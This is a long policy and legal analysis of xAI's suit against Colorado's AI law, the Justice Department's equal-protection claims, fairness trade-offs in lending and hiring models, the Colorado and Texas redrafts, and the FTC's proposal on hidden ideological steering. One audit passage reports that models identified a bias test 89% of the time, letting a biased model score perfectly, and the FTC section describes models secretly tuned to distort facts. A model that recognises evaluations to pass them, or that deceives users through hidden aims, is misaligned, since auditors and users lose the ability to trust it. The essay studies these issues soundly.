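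In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression* (2026), David Inserra, a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, placed the law in a decade of Colorado disputes over how far antidiscrimination rules may govern speakers. The Cato Institute's *Cato Expert Colorado's AI Law Hands Government Control Over Speech* quotes his warning that conservative states could easily pass a bill barring AI tools from generating different content.

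His warning suggests a test in which a conservative state copies Colorado's law but removes the exemption and declares that any use of AI to favor minority applicants counts as algorithmic discrimination. If that law covered only hiring decisions, it would regulate conduct, as Colorado's did, and a developer who believed in affirmative action would have no better free-speech claim than xAI has. Either state's law would be unconstitutional if it reached what a chatbot tells a student about affirmative action. A court that accepted xAI's broader theory would have to strike down both laws even for hiring, and then explain why an employer's ordinary duty not to discriminate survives when a language model screens the applicants.

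## The claim that preventing unequal outcomes makes AI less truthful

The Justice Department avoids that problem by attacking part of the ordinary duty. On April 24, 2026, it asked to join xAI's suit against Colorado, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. According to Axios, the department had never intervened in a case against a state's AI rules. The judge's order has no bearing on the merits. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join an equal-protection case once the attorney general certifies its public importance, and Colorado did not object, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

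The department's complaint relies only on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and makes no free-speech argument. The clause limits a state's power to treat people differently because of traits such as race, sex or religion. A state's racial classifications must usually survive strict scrutiny.

### Compelling discrimination and permitting it

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), labels the complaint's two counts "compelled discrimination" and "authorized discrimination."

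The department argues that the compulsion works through fear of liability. It reasons that a company that could be sued over a disparity will adjust its model until the disparity disappears. If the number of jobs or university places is fixed, the company can remove the disparity only by turning some people away because of their race or sex. The department predicts in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance," although no court has found the original results unlawful.

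This worry is older than AI. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated by race when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. White candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that an employer may take such a step only with strong evidence that it would otherwise lose the suit. It decided the case under the employment statute, but Justice Scalia warned in a concurrence that the Court would someday have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

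The department's claim that Colorado imposes liability on "statistics alone" is the weak point in its argument. In a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must identify the policy that caused a disparity, partly to avoid pushing defendants toward quotas. If "unlawful" in Colorado's statute includes the limits of existing law, the state can point to safeguards like that one. The department would then have to argue that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional even with the safeguards, and a court that agreed would put much of federal employment and housing law in doubt. Barnes & Thornburg thinks the theory could restrict federal agencies as well as states.

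In the other count, the department challenges the law's diversity exemption, which it says authorizes intentional discrimination. Private companies cannot violate the Equal Protection Clause, so the department has to tie their conduct to the state. It has some precedent in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), where the Supreme Court struck down an amendment to California's constitution because it encouraged private racial discrimination. The amendment protected property owners' freedom to refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose.

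Colorado's exemption does much less than that amendment. It exempts some conduct from one state law, and an employer who used AI to prefer applicants of one race would usually still be breaking federal law. The department still has a better case here than it does on compulsion. If a court read the exemption to cover preferences as well as outreach, Colorado would struggle to defend it, because the Supreme Court rejected race-based university admissions in 2023 and has said repeatedly that a general wish to make up for society's past discrimination does not justify racial preferences.

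Neither count depends on whether Grok's output is speech. Suppose a bank scores applicants with a simple formula that uses only income and debt. Nobody would call the formula an opinion, so xAI's theory would help the bank little, but the department's theory would still apply in full. But if a state ordered chatbots to praise affirmative action, the order would violate the First Amendment without sorting anyone by race.

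A ruling may take a long time, because xAI does not have to request a preliminary injunction until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its rules. Under an order of April 27, the state may not open an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law that legislators passed in the same session.

### How "false results" entered the dispute

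When the Justice Department (2026) announced its intervention, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias." An equal-protection claim, however, does not require proof that a model's output is untrue.

The claim comes from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that the Colorado law "may even force AI models to produce false results" so that companies can avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. By April, the claim was being made without the "may." The order also quotes the statute's phrase "differential treatment or impact" but omits the preceding word, "unlawful."

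The order turns the idea into policy but contains no example of a false result. Trump told the Commerce Department to list state laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs," and told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides them. The Commerce list was due on March 11, 2026, but had not appeared by late April, according to the lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, greeted the Justice Department's intervention in that lawsuit with a post on X that used nearly the same words about "truthful output."

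The reasoning behind these phrases seems to be that an accurate model will show any real difference between two groups, so a law that penalizes the difference penalizes accuracy. Part of this follows from arithmetic.

### A bank with two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, Blue and Green. If it lent to everyone, 500 Blue applicants and 300 Green applicants would repay, so the groups' base rates of repayment are 50% and 30%.

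In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay, and 80% of those it approves do repay. It therefore approves 500 Blue applicants, of whom 400 repay, and 300 Green applicants, of whom 240 repay.

The approval rates are 50% and 30%, so the selection ratio is 0.6. In 1978 federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The guideline was written for employment, not lending, and a low ratio does not prove a violation, but a cautious bank might well aim for 0.8.

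This model is fair by two reasonable standards. Applicants who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in either group, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay in either group. The model is unfair by a third standard, equal false positive rates, because it approves 100 of the 500 Blue applicants who would default (20%) but only 60 of the 700 Green applicants who would default (8.6%).

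No adjustment can equalize those rates while leaving the two 80% figures and the base rates alone. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the model approves, and *v* the share of approved people who repay. The model correctly approves a fraction *p* × *t* of the group. Since those people make up a fraction *v* of all approvals, total approvals are *p* × *t* / *v*, and mistaken approvals are *p* × *t* × (1 − *v*) / *v*. Dividing by the share of the group that would default, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

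false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

For the Blue group this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For the Green group it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 8.6%. If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false approvals.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both were right. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white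 defendants reoffended within two years, so a tool that met the maker's standard had to fail ProPublica's. (A false positive hurts the defendant in that setting, while in the bank example it is a loan to someone who will default.)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people who get a score of 70% turn out positive. The other two are that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

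All three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions concern how well scores match what people actually do, so the conflict among them is not a conflict between fairness and truth. It applies equally to a human loan officer, because the proof covers any method of assigning scores. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend which condition to relax. Chouldechova leans, at least in some cases, toward equalizing the error rates by letting a high-risk rating mean somewhat different things for different groups.

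The four-fifths guideline is a different kind of measure because it ignores who would repay, and here the government has a real point. A perfect model would approve exactly 500 Blue and 300 Green applicants, and its ratio would still be 0.6. If a law required 0.8 regardless of the facts, a bank with these applicants could comply only by making some mistakes. For example, if it kept its 500 Blue approvals and raised Green approvals to 400, it would have to approve 100 of the 700 Green applicants it had turned down, and only 60 of those 700 would repay.

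Colorado's law set no such ratio, and disparate-impact doctrine does not require one. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), even if a lender justifies its model by showing that it predicts default reasonably well, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a "less discriminatory alternative," a process that would serve the lender's goals equally well with less disparity. So the doctrine, properly applied, does not require a lender to accept worse predictions. The Justice Department would answer that companies adjust their models to avoid lawsuits, before any judge can apply the doctrine properly. The Colorado law is suspended and has produced no record to test that prediction.

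### When the model predicts the wrong thing

In the bank example, everyone knows who would repay. Real training data often record something else.

The best-known case, which predates chatbots, is a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Among patients the algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer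 and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An official who read "false results" literally would reach the opposite of the right conclusion in this case. The algorithm predicted cost fairly well, by some measures. Its scores became misleading when hospitals treated them as a measure of illness. A model trained to predict illness would have been more accurate for the hospitals' purpose and less unequal.

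Something similar can happen with language models. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the work of a mortgage loan officer, using synthetic financial records. The best commercial model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. The paper also found that non-English names biased models' judgments of whether an applicant was foreign. A method for calibrating the models' confidence raised the top score to 83.6% and reduced the bias.

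Accuracy and equality do not always improve together. A 2022 study of credit markets by Fuster and three co-authors found that machine learning could predict better and still widen the disparities between racial groups, because the groups did not benefit equally from the better predictions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites the study as a warning about automated decisions in general.

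It can be hard to tell which situation a company is in. A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Chouldechova raises a related doubt about her own data, which record whether police caught someone, not whether that person committed a crime. In the FBI's 2015 figures, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates of 51% and 39% are skewed. A selection ratio of 0.6 could reflect a true difference between groups, a badly measured one, or a mixture, and so could a model's apparent accuracy.

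### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Even with a well-chosen target, a developer can choose between models. Retraining with a different random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point, can produce a model that is about as accurate overall but wrong about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

Suppose the bank trains a second model on the same applicants:

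| | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue applicants approved | 500 (400 repay) | 440 (370 repay) |
| Green applicants approved | 300 (240 repay) | 360 (270 repay) |
| Selection ratio | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| All approvals | 800 (640 repay) | 800 (640 repay) |
| Would-be repayers approved, Blue | 80% | 74% |
| Would-be repayers approved, Green | 80% | 90% |

With either model, the bank makes the same number of loans, collects on the same number, and wrongly rejects the same number of people. If the loans are the same size, the bank has no commercial reason to prefer one model, and neither is more truthful. Yet the second model satisfies the four-fifths guideline, so a requirement to reduce disparities does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

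But it does redistribute the mistakes. Sixty fewer Blue applicants get loans, and a Blue applicant who would repay is now less likely to get one than a Green applicant who would. The example refutes the department's "false results" objection but not its "zero-sum" objection.

How often a real bank could find such a model is disputed. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. They conclude that a company cannot call its model "necessary" if reasonable effort would have found a better one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a rule for when a developer can stop retraining. As the developer retrains, the method calculates an upper limit on how much further the disparity is likely to fall, which the developer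 can use to show a court that more retraining would be pointless. The limit applies only to retraining, and a better prediction target or new data might reduce the disparity further.

A court would still have to decide whether choosing a model for its racial results is itself racial discrimination. The bank can argue that it applies one model to everyone and that the model need not take anyone's race as an input. A rejected Blue applicant can reply that the bank picked this model because of race, much as New Haven threw out its exam. *Ricci* helps the applicant, but it concerned a test that people had already taken, and the Court objected less to employers who try to design a fair test beforehand. A bank that chooses between models before anyone applies is in a stronger position than one that switches after seeing who was rejected.

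### Predictions, decisions and statements of fact

"This applicant has a 62% chance of repaying" is a prediction that can be wrong. One can check such predictions by seeing whether about 62% of the people who got that score repaid. If a bank that feared a lawsuit made its model report 62% for people who repay 45% of the time, the output would be false in the ordinary sense, and Trump's description would be accurate.

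A decision rule such as "approve everyone above 60%" may be foolish, unfair or illegal, but it isn't true or false. The bank could lower the cutoff to 50% for everyone, or lower it only for Green applicants. Neither change would alter the predictions, so they would be as accurate as before. Lowering the cutoff only for Green applicants would be disparate treatment, which US lending law forbids when the groups are races. The right objection to separate cutoffs is that they treat applicants unequally. The department makes this objection in its complaint but obscures it in its press release.

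Whether Green applicants repay less often than Blue applicants is a factual question that a user might ask a chatbot. If a state punished the developer for the chatbot's true answer, it would be suppressing a truth, and the First Amendment would be the right defense. Colorado's law did not apply to such answers.

Language models blur these distinctions. When an employer gives a model a résumé and asks, "Should we interview this person?", the answer "no" combines a prediction about how the applicant would do with an unstated cutoff. If the developer then retrains the model to reduce a disparity, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the retraining made the predictions worse or only moved the cutoff. An employer could avoid much of this problem by asking the model for a score and setting the cutoff itself.

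### What tests of language models have found

Most tests of language models avoid the base-rate problem by comparing matched pairs. Researchers submit the same application under different names, some more common among white Americans and some among Black Americans. Everything else relevant to the decision is identical, so if the model's answers consistently differ with the name, the gap doesn't reflect a difference in qualifications, and correcting it wouldn't hide any truth about the applicants' qualifications.

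*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five models as loan officers. With a simple prompt, race made a difference in 51% of the credit-score cases. Three of the models produced interest-rate gaps at least as large as the 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points) that an earlier study had found in mortgage lending before adjusting for borrowers' finances. Adding details such as income, loan amount and the loan's size relative to the home's value generally reduced the gaps, but four of the five models still had a larger gap than the earlier study found after adjusting for borrowers' finances.

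Hiring tools already face litigation under older laws. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. In their own study, they gave 14 models about 6,000 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

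GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, returned a yes for white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding names. A large field experiment found a somewhat smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, in one case by 5.8 points.

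Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first removed the old bias, then overcorrected, and has recently moved toward neutrality. That is plausible, but they did not examine how anyone trained the models, and their sample includes only one model from 2023. The overcorrection gives some support to the fear that efforts against bias can produce bias in the other direction. A bias law could also cover that reverse bias, because Colorado's definition protected people of every race.

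A more recent test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found less evidence of bias. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and the sorting of emergency patients to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each area, they used 12 basic profiles under 40 different names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the Black–white gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

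The result is most reliable for hiring. In lending and emergency care, the test could not rule out a ranking penalty as small as the one an earlier study reported for charitable aid. Names are also a weak signal of race, and a model might react more to dialect or a photograph. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but some companies leave it on.

They also found problems with testing that would affect enforcement of a bias law. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic trait they measured, or more. When they showed a model four identical applications under names associated with different races, it ranked all four equally every time. When they then asked an open-ended question about the request's purpose, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also gave equal rankings every time to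 applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the equal rankings are not evidence of racial fairness. A biased model could therefore get a perfect score if an attorney general tested it this way.

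## Two redrafted bias laws: Colorado in 2026 and Texas

Colorado no longer requires AI developers to prevent biased decisions. In May 2026, with xAI's suit pending, legislators repealed the 2024 law and passed a narrower one. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that a working group had been drafting the new law since fall 2025. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who introduced the original, sponsored the replacement, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad support from both parties. Texas took a different approach a year earlier with an AI law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits only intentional discrimination.

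### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It regulates software that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about an individual. The law applies only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
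|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Its own definition of algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| Risk programs and yearly impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice that AI is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after a rejection | The reasons | The decision and the software's role in it, within 30 days |
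| Challenging a rejection | Correction of data, appeal | Correction of data, human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Liability for a biased decision | New duty, enforced by the attorney general | Existing discrimination law, with fault divided between developer and deployer |

The redraft removed the diversity exemption along with the definition it qualified. An employer who uses AI to prefer applicants of one race is now subject to the same discrimination law as one who does so without AI. The Justice Department therefore has nothing left to challenge under its "authorized discrimination" count. It could still argue that fear of liability compels companies to adjust their results, but that liability would now come from ordinary discrimination law, which the department would have to challenge directly.

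The new liability section also clears up the old doubt about the word "unlawful." A developer can be liable only in a suit under the state's antidiscrimination laws, and only if the customer used the software as the developer intended or marketed it. Its liability is limited to its share of the fault. So a court must find that a decision was illegal before it holds anyone responsible for bias. This is much closer to *Pittsburgh Press*, where the newspaper's columns helped employers break an existing law, than to a separate duty to build a fair model.

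Legislators also rewrote the exclusion for chatbots. Under the 2024 law, a chatbot qualified for it only if its use policy banned "discriminatory or harmful" content. Now the policy must ban using the chatbot's output in consequential decisions, and nobody may market or configure the chatbot for that purpose. A developer can meet these conditions without adopting a speech code. The law separately excludes search, advertising and content moderation.

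Developers still have to tell customers about the categories of training data, the software's known limitations, and its "known harmful or inappropriate uses." Calling a use harmful is a judgment, but the developer makes it about its own product, in its own words, and without having to adopt a state definition of fairness. xAI could still object to this disclosure as compelled speech, though its argument would be much weaker than the one it had against the 90-day notice. The Federal Trade Commission has a separate objection to the revised law.

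The word "known" creates another problem, because a developer that never checks whether its software gives mothers lower scores has nothing to disclose. The 2024 law covered reasonably foreseeable risks and required developers to describe how they had tested for them, but the new law requires no testing.

### The attorney general's draft rules

Attorney General Philip Weiser has to adopt rules on explanations and human review before the law takes effect. His office published the first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on August 11. The draft also covers a new chatbot safety law, which deals mainly with minors and self-harm.

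The statute requires an employer to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The draft would also require the employer to give the principal reasons in specific terms, so citing a credit score and length of employment would be enough, but citing "internal standards" would not. If the software inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from work history and location, and the inference contributed to the rejection, the employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. Employers could argue that Weiser is restoring a duty the legislature removed.

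An employer that cannot accurately explain why the software influenced the decision would violate the draft rule. This is hard to do with a language model, because the reasons it generates for a low ranking may not be what produced the ranking. Some employers may switch to simpler software. But the rule does not specify whom they should hire or define a fair result, and the draft cautions that a reason's inclusion in a sample notice does not imply that it is legal.

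Human review could be superficial. The reviewer must have the power to reverse the decision, must not use AI, and where feasible should not be the person who made the original decision. Yet in one of the draft's examples, a store rejects a customer for a credit card, and the reviewer confirms the rejection after checking only that the software worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was too low. Such a review would miss bias in the design itself. Under the draft, the reviewer should look more fully at the evidence when the software may have considered the wrong factors, but often the rejected applicant has to notice that problem.

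The main dispute has been over when software "materially influences" a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, explains that an interim draft of October 6 adopted one of them. That draft presumes influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matched the outcome. The August draft contained a similar presumption, which Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* applied to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

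Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter who reaches the same conclusion independently would also trigger the presumption. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Without some presumption, nearly every employer could say that a person made the final choice.

The department held its public hearing on October 26. Business groups complained about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups jointly asked for stronger rules. As of early December, there is no sign of final rules. The statute doesn't make its January 1 effective date depend on them, although Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals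 and Replaces Landmark AI Act, Publishes Draft Rules* says the law takes effect then only if Weiser has finished the rules.

Weiser's office has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw points out that the promise is not binding and that the office has not defined those words. This is a smaller version of xAI's earlier worry that an attorney general could choose his targets. The law limits that discretion somewhat. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible and the company did not act knowingly or repeatedly. From 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many cases the office brought and how many companies got time to fix a violation. A challenger could not tell from those totals whether the office favors anyone, but could look up the cases behind them.

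There may not be many cases. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for this work for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### What the April 27 order suspends

Even after January 1, the attorney general cannot enforce the new law right away, because the April 27 order in xAI's suit also covers it. If Weiser adopted the rules on December 31, xAI would have 28 days, until January 28, 2027, to request a preliminary injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. A ruling could easily take months more.

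The order, as reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction. This seems to do more than delay enforcement, since the attorney general apparently could not pursue an employer who ignored the notice requirement in January, even if Colorado later won. The text does not limit this protection to xAI.

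Because the repeal takes effect only on January 1, 2027, a literal reader could conclude that the 2024 duties have applied since June 30, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, nevertheless describes the 2024 law as "never implemented," and the order means the question makes little practical difference. The order does not stop rejected applicants from suing under other discrimination laws.

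xAI now has to decide what is left to challenge. Between the April order and mid-November, the docket shows only a lawyer's withdrawal in October. The complaint's best targets were the diversity exemption, the disclosures based on the state's definition, and the 90-day notice, and the new law contains none of them.

### How Texas moved from effects to intent

Texas's approach was initially closer to Colorado's. According to LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB1709 Compare Versions* (2025), Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which a deployed AI system "creates an unlawful discrimination." The definition did not require intent. Capriglione introduced a new version in March 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legislature adopted Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance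 Bill (HB 149)*.

The final act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The act also prohibits some other intentional misuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes the act's obligations for companies as fewer and much narrower than those in Colorado's 2024 law.

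The discrimination section's intent requirement excludes inadvertent bias, which was one of the concerns behind the bill. According to a Texas Legislature analysis, witnesses had warned about unchecked AI systems that may "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make harmful mistakes.

The reach of the Texas act depends on how courts define intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans in a state where more than 98% of veterans were men. Legislators obviously knew the preference would disadvantage women, but the Court held that intent to discriminate means choosing a policy at least partly because it harms a group, not merely despite that harm. *Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, not a Texas statute, but if Texas courts borrow its definition, a developer could see in its own tests that a product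 disadvantages women, sell it anyway, and still lack the intent the act requires.

Capriglione's bill also addressed political opinions directly at one stage. An introduced version on the Texas Legislature's website defined "political viewpoint discrimination" as a kind of "intentional limitation." The clause was probably aimed at social media, since the same list of definitions included "interactive computer service," the usual legal term for an online platform. The enacted law doesn't prohibit political viewpoint discrimination, but it does forbid developing or deploying AI with the sole intent of impairing someone's constitutional rights.

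The clause would have been hard to defend in court, whatever the legislature's reason for dropping it. An official enforcing it would have had to decide whether a platform had treated some political opinions unfairly and then order the platform to treat them better. The Supreme Court had already rejected that aim in *Moody*, which concerned an earlier Texas law. So a ban on viewpoint discrimination can itself control speech.

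The surviving intent test avoids most of that, and it also addresses the Justice Department's complaint about compulsion. A company has little reason to adjust its results by race if unequal results alone cannot make it liable. But investigating intent is not perfectly neutral, because an attorney general who needs to prove it will look at what a developer's executives have written, including their opinions about race and sex. The Supreme Court allowed this kind of evidence in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), a case about longer sentences for hate crimes. If two companies sold equally biased software, the one with outspoken executives would therefore be easier to prosecute.

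### One résumé tool under both laws

The Denver accounting firm that had Grok summarize résumés might now fall outside Colorado's law. The statute excludes software that only presents information for human review, without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision. (A summary that calls someone's work history "unstable" may still count as an inference.)

Suppose the firm instead buys a tool that scores résumés. The firm has 300 applicants, half of them women, and interviews the 30 with the highest scores. The tool subtracts points for any career break longer than six months, which hurts many women who took maternity leave. The firm interviews 21 men and 9 women, or 14% of the male applicants and 6% of the female applicants. The selection ratio is 0.43, far below the four-fifths guideline, even though nobody at the firm or the vendor wanted this result.

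Under Colorado's new law, the firm must tell applicants that it uses the tool and send an explanation to the 270 it rejects. If the draft rules are adopted, a mother who took two years off will learn that the gap counted against her. She can ask for a human review, and a sensible reviewer may interview her. That would not help the other 140 women the firm rejected, and her letter would not include the 14% and 6% rates.

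To challenge the practice itself, she would have to sue. She could bring a disparate-impact claim under federal employment law, and the firm would have to justify penalizing career breaks. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so she would probably have to bring the case herself. If she sued under Colorado's antidiscrimination law, the court could also assign some fault to the vendor, but that would help her only to the extent that the state law covers unintended disparities.

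If the firm were in Dallas, it would not have to tell her that software had scored her résumé. The Texas attorney general could not win with the interview rates alone, and might not win even with proof that the vendor knew about them. She would have the same federal claim as in Denver but might never learn there was a tool to challenge.

If the manager had told the tool to mark down women who seemed likely to have children, Texas could penalize the firm, and existing discrimination law would cover the same act in Colorado. The result should be the same if the manager had told the tool to mark down men to balance the staff, because neither statute treats one motive more leniently than the other.

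Cases like the manager's instruction are easy but probably rarer, because models usually pick up bias from data or training without anybody asking for it. The racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found in hiring decisions changed direction between older and newer models, and there is no evidence that any developer wanted either result. Texas's law is easier to defend against a charge of viewpoint control, but it misses most of this unintended bias. Colorado's law gives individuals a better chance of noticing it, if they read the letter, understand it and respond.

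Neither law requires anyone to compare the 14% with the 6%. A legislature could change that by requiring vendors to test their tools and give customers the results. It would then have to specify which differences to measure, or let each vendor choose a flattering measure. Specifying them would revive part of xAI's objection to the 2024 disclosures, that the state was making companies describe their products by its own contested standard of fairness. A rule that required only interview rates by group, without a label such as "discrimination", would be easier to defend as a factual disclosure.

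## The Federal Trade Commission's proposal to treat hidden steering as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objects even to Colorado's narrower law. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy under which a developer may be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers a model toward an ideological aim, even to comply with a state law. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0, according to the FTC's announcement. The Federal Register published the text on July 7 as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with public comments due by July 31.

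Trump assigned the subject to the Commission in Executive Order 14365. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups (2026) point out that the order gave the Commission no discretion to decide whether the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws. The Commission had to explain when the ban does so.

### From advertising to a hidden aim

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 test, a company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a reasonable person about something material, meaning likely to affect the person's choices.

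The Commission starts with developers' marketing, quoting xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's statement that it trained its chatbot Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure." It infers from such claims, and from the general pitch that AI solves people's problems, a promise that each system aims for the best output that technology and budget allow. It then argues that users believe this promise. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission cites one AI developer's finding that people accept a system's output without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. The Commission concludes that a developer misleads users if it deliberately makes the system pursue some other aim without telling them.

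The Commission's main example, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts." The closest real event is probably Google's Gemini drawing 1940s German soldiers of various ethnicities. Google later explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Because Google intended the steering but not the absurd result, it is hard to tell whether the Commission would call this deception.

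The developer's motive does not matter under this theory. According to Steptoe, the motives the Commission mentions include pressure from a state law, public anger over politically sensitive answers, and the developer's own policy preferences.

### What a company must tell its users

Because the alleged lie is about the system's aim, the Commission can avoid treating ordinary mistakes as deception. A developer does not violate Section 5 just because its chatbot invents a court case through ordinary error, but it might if it misstates how often that happens.

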